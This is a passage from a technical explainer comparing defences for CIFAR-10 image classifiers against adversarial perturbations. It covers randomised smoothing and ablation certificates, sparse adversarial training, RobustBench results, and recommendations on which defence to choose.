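Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies receives label A. Moving the original image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of copies by r. If r is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share for A can't fall far, whatever the network does at individual points. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move, which gives

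share for A after the move ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative function of the normal distribution. With two labels or more, A is certain to win as long as its share stays above one half, so no perturbation shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate a network's margin from its errors on noisy images. For a single network, the estimate is exact only if the boundary is flat, and on their panda photograph it was about ten times too large. A flat boundary is the worst case for the vote, so there the expression gives a guaranteed minimum margin for any network.

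A network trained on noise has no such guarantee when it classifies a single clean image. The images it misclassifies may fill a region so thin that random copies almost never land there. Such a region barely affects a vote, but an attacker can alter an image so that it falls in the region. Training on noise still matters for smoothing, because the network must label most noisy copies correctly for p to be high.

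The program can only estimate p by sampling, which limits the distance it can guarantee. If all of 1,000 copies receive label A, then p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which guarantees the label within a distance of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the distance rises only to 0.95. FGSM at 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74, and guaranteeing the label over that distance would require fewer than two errors in a trillion copies. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise, even for networks trained on it.

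Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that certified defences often slow down classification considerably or do worse than adversarial training under actual attacks. Smoothing suits someone who needs proven robustness to small L2 perturbations and can run the classifier thousands of times per image.

### Hiding most of the pixels

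In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi applied voting to attacks that change only a few pixels. Their method, randomised ablation, keeps k randomly chosen pixels, hides the rest, classifies what remains and repeats this with new random choices. An attacker who changes m pixels can affect only the copies that keep at least one of them. In an image of d pixels, the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(d − m, k)/C(d, k)

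where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If label A wins a share p of the votes and p − Δ is above one half, no change to any m pixels can overturn the result. This is an L0 certificate, and it holds even if the attacker picks the best possible pixels and colours.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, the formula gives:

| Pixels kept | Copies that one changed pixel can affect | Copies that four can affect | Most changed pixels the vote could withstand |
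| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 5% | 19% | 13 |
| 102 | 10% | 34% | 6 |
| 512 | 50% | 94% | 0 |
| 1,020 | 99.6% | Nearly 100% | 0 |

The last row corresponds to altering four random pixels at classification time. Even with a vote over unlimited copies, this can't guarantee safety against a single changed pixel, because that pixel remains in almost every copy. The guarantee comes from hiding most of the image, so the network must be able to classify the small part that is left. The missing-pixel experiments by Hosseini and colleagues suggest that this is feasible on CIFAR-10. The guarantee doesn't cover FGSM, which can change every pixel and so affect every copy.

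### When the attacker really does change a few pixels

Against an attacker who can repaint a handful of pixels, adversarial training works best with attacks of that kind. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on a sparse version of PGD, which searches for both the positions and the colours. They then tested whether an attacker could cause an error by changing up to 20 pixels, using an ensemble of sparse attacks:

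| Training on sparse attacks (2025) | Clean | Robust, 20 pixels | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 steps, ordinary loss | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| 20 steps, TRADES loss | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| 20 steps, TRADES loss, soft labels and noise | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| One step, TRADES loss, soft labels and noise | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

The TRADES loss balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions under attack. Soft labels replace the single correct label with probabilities, which here are based partly on the network's own earlier predictions.

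With the ordinary loss, accuracy under one-step training collapsed to 0.0% because a single step selects poor positions. Adding N-FGSM's noise raised it only to 0.3%. Once soft labels and the TRADES loss had stabilised training, the same noise raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0%. Here too, noise can help but cannot replace an attack that searches for harmful changes. Random few-pixel training selects positions even less well than the one-step attack does.

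Robustness to FGSM-style attacks gives little protection here. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that repeatedly swaps a few of the altered pixels for others. The gradient suggests which pixels to swap and what colours to use, and the attack keeps a swap only if it actually brings the network closer to an error. It left these shares of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified:

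| Network (tested 2026) | Pixels changed | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5 | 6.0% |
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.1% |
| Five networks trained against L∞ attacks | 20 | 3.1% to 8.5% |
| Trained against sparse attacks, TRADES loss | 20 | 58.0% |

The choice of attack matters as much as it does for FGSM. On the network in the last row, sparse PGD left at least 80.5% of images correctly classified, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated robustness by more than 20 points. Someone who tries random few-pixel training against few-pixel attacks should use this attack or the ensemble, because most random changes are harmless.

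### The current yardstick

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255. In April 2026, the leading network scored 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under AutoAttack. The network in second place scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a better-suited attack reduced its accuracy to 73.1%. An ordinary network on the list scored 94.8% on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

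The leading network is much larger than those in most of the experiments above, and it trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the real ones. Its paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), predicts that accuracy on attacked images will level off near 90% however much computing power researchers use. People also score about 90% on these images, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. Defences that rely on randomness at classification time don't appear on the leaderboard. Huang and colleagues explain that such defences often fail against attacks designed for them and take more work to test properly.

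*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated how much this robustness reduces clean accuracy. The 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 list, none newer than 2024, average 87.5%, which is 12.0 points below the best standard network and 7.6 points below standard networks with the same or a similar design. The second gap is the fairer estimate of the loss from adversarial training. For the ten most robust networks, the gap to the best standard network is only 5.9 points.

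### Which defence to use

The table compares the main options on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM's robust accuracy is an estimate from RobustBench's entry for GradAlign, which performs similarly:

| Defence | What the randomness does | Main cost | Clean accuracy | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random few-pixel training | Supplies all the changes | Almost none | Probably a small loss | Not measured against FGSM |
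| Random-start FGSM | Varies the start of the attack | 2 backpropagation rounds per batch | 83.3% | 43.2% under AutoAttack, if training doesn't collapse |
| N-FGSM | Helps prevent collapse | 2 rounds per batch | About 80% | About 44% under AutoAttack |
| Seven-step PGD training (2017) | Varies the start of the attack | 8 rounds per batch | 87.1% | 44.0% under AutoAttack |
| Noise in training and testing | Disrupts the attacker's pattern | Almost none | 68.5%, from 74.5% | 12.0% under an averaging attack |
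| Randomised smoothing | Produces the votes | Thousands of evaluations per image | Falls as σ grows | Proven, for small L2 changes |
| Randomised ablation | Hides altered pixels | Many evaluations per image | Falls as more pixels are hidden | Proven, for a few changed pixels |
| One-step sparse adversarial training | Adds a little stability | 50 minutes of training | 82.5% | 63.0% with 20 pixels changed |

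**Natural image corruption.** Random pixel changes are a sensible choice for handling faulty pixels or a noisy camera, because they resemble the expected damage. Altering a tenth of the training images gave most of the benefit in the 2026 salt-and-pepper experiments. Gaussian noise or a mixture of augmentations such as PixMix makes more sense when the type of corruption is unknown. Low-contrast images need a separate test because heavy noise training has badly reduced accuracy on them.

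Testing random few-pixel training against FGSM alone is a reasonable experiment for a course or small project, though the result is quite likely to be inconclusive. Networks trained with Gaussian noise of the same length and with N-FGSM make good comparisons, and each takes minutes to train on a modern graphics card. Testing against PGD as well is worth the small extra effort, because a result under FGSM alone supports claims only about that attack.

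Random few-pixel training shouldn't be the main defence against a real attacker. For small changes to every pixel (L∞ attacks), the best starting point is multi-step adversarial training, or an existing robust network if one fits the task. If computing time is short, the fallback is N-FGSM, with PGD checks during training and a saved copy of the network from before any collapse. For an attacker who can repaint a few pixels, the right choice is sparse adversarial training, or randomised ablation if the user needs a proof. Someone who faces both kinds of attack has to train and test for both, since the networks trained against L∞ attacks kept less than 9% accuracy when 20 pixels changed.
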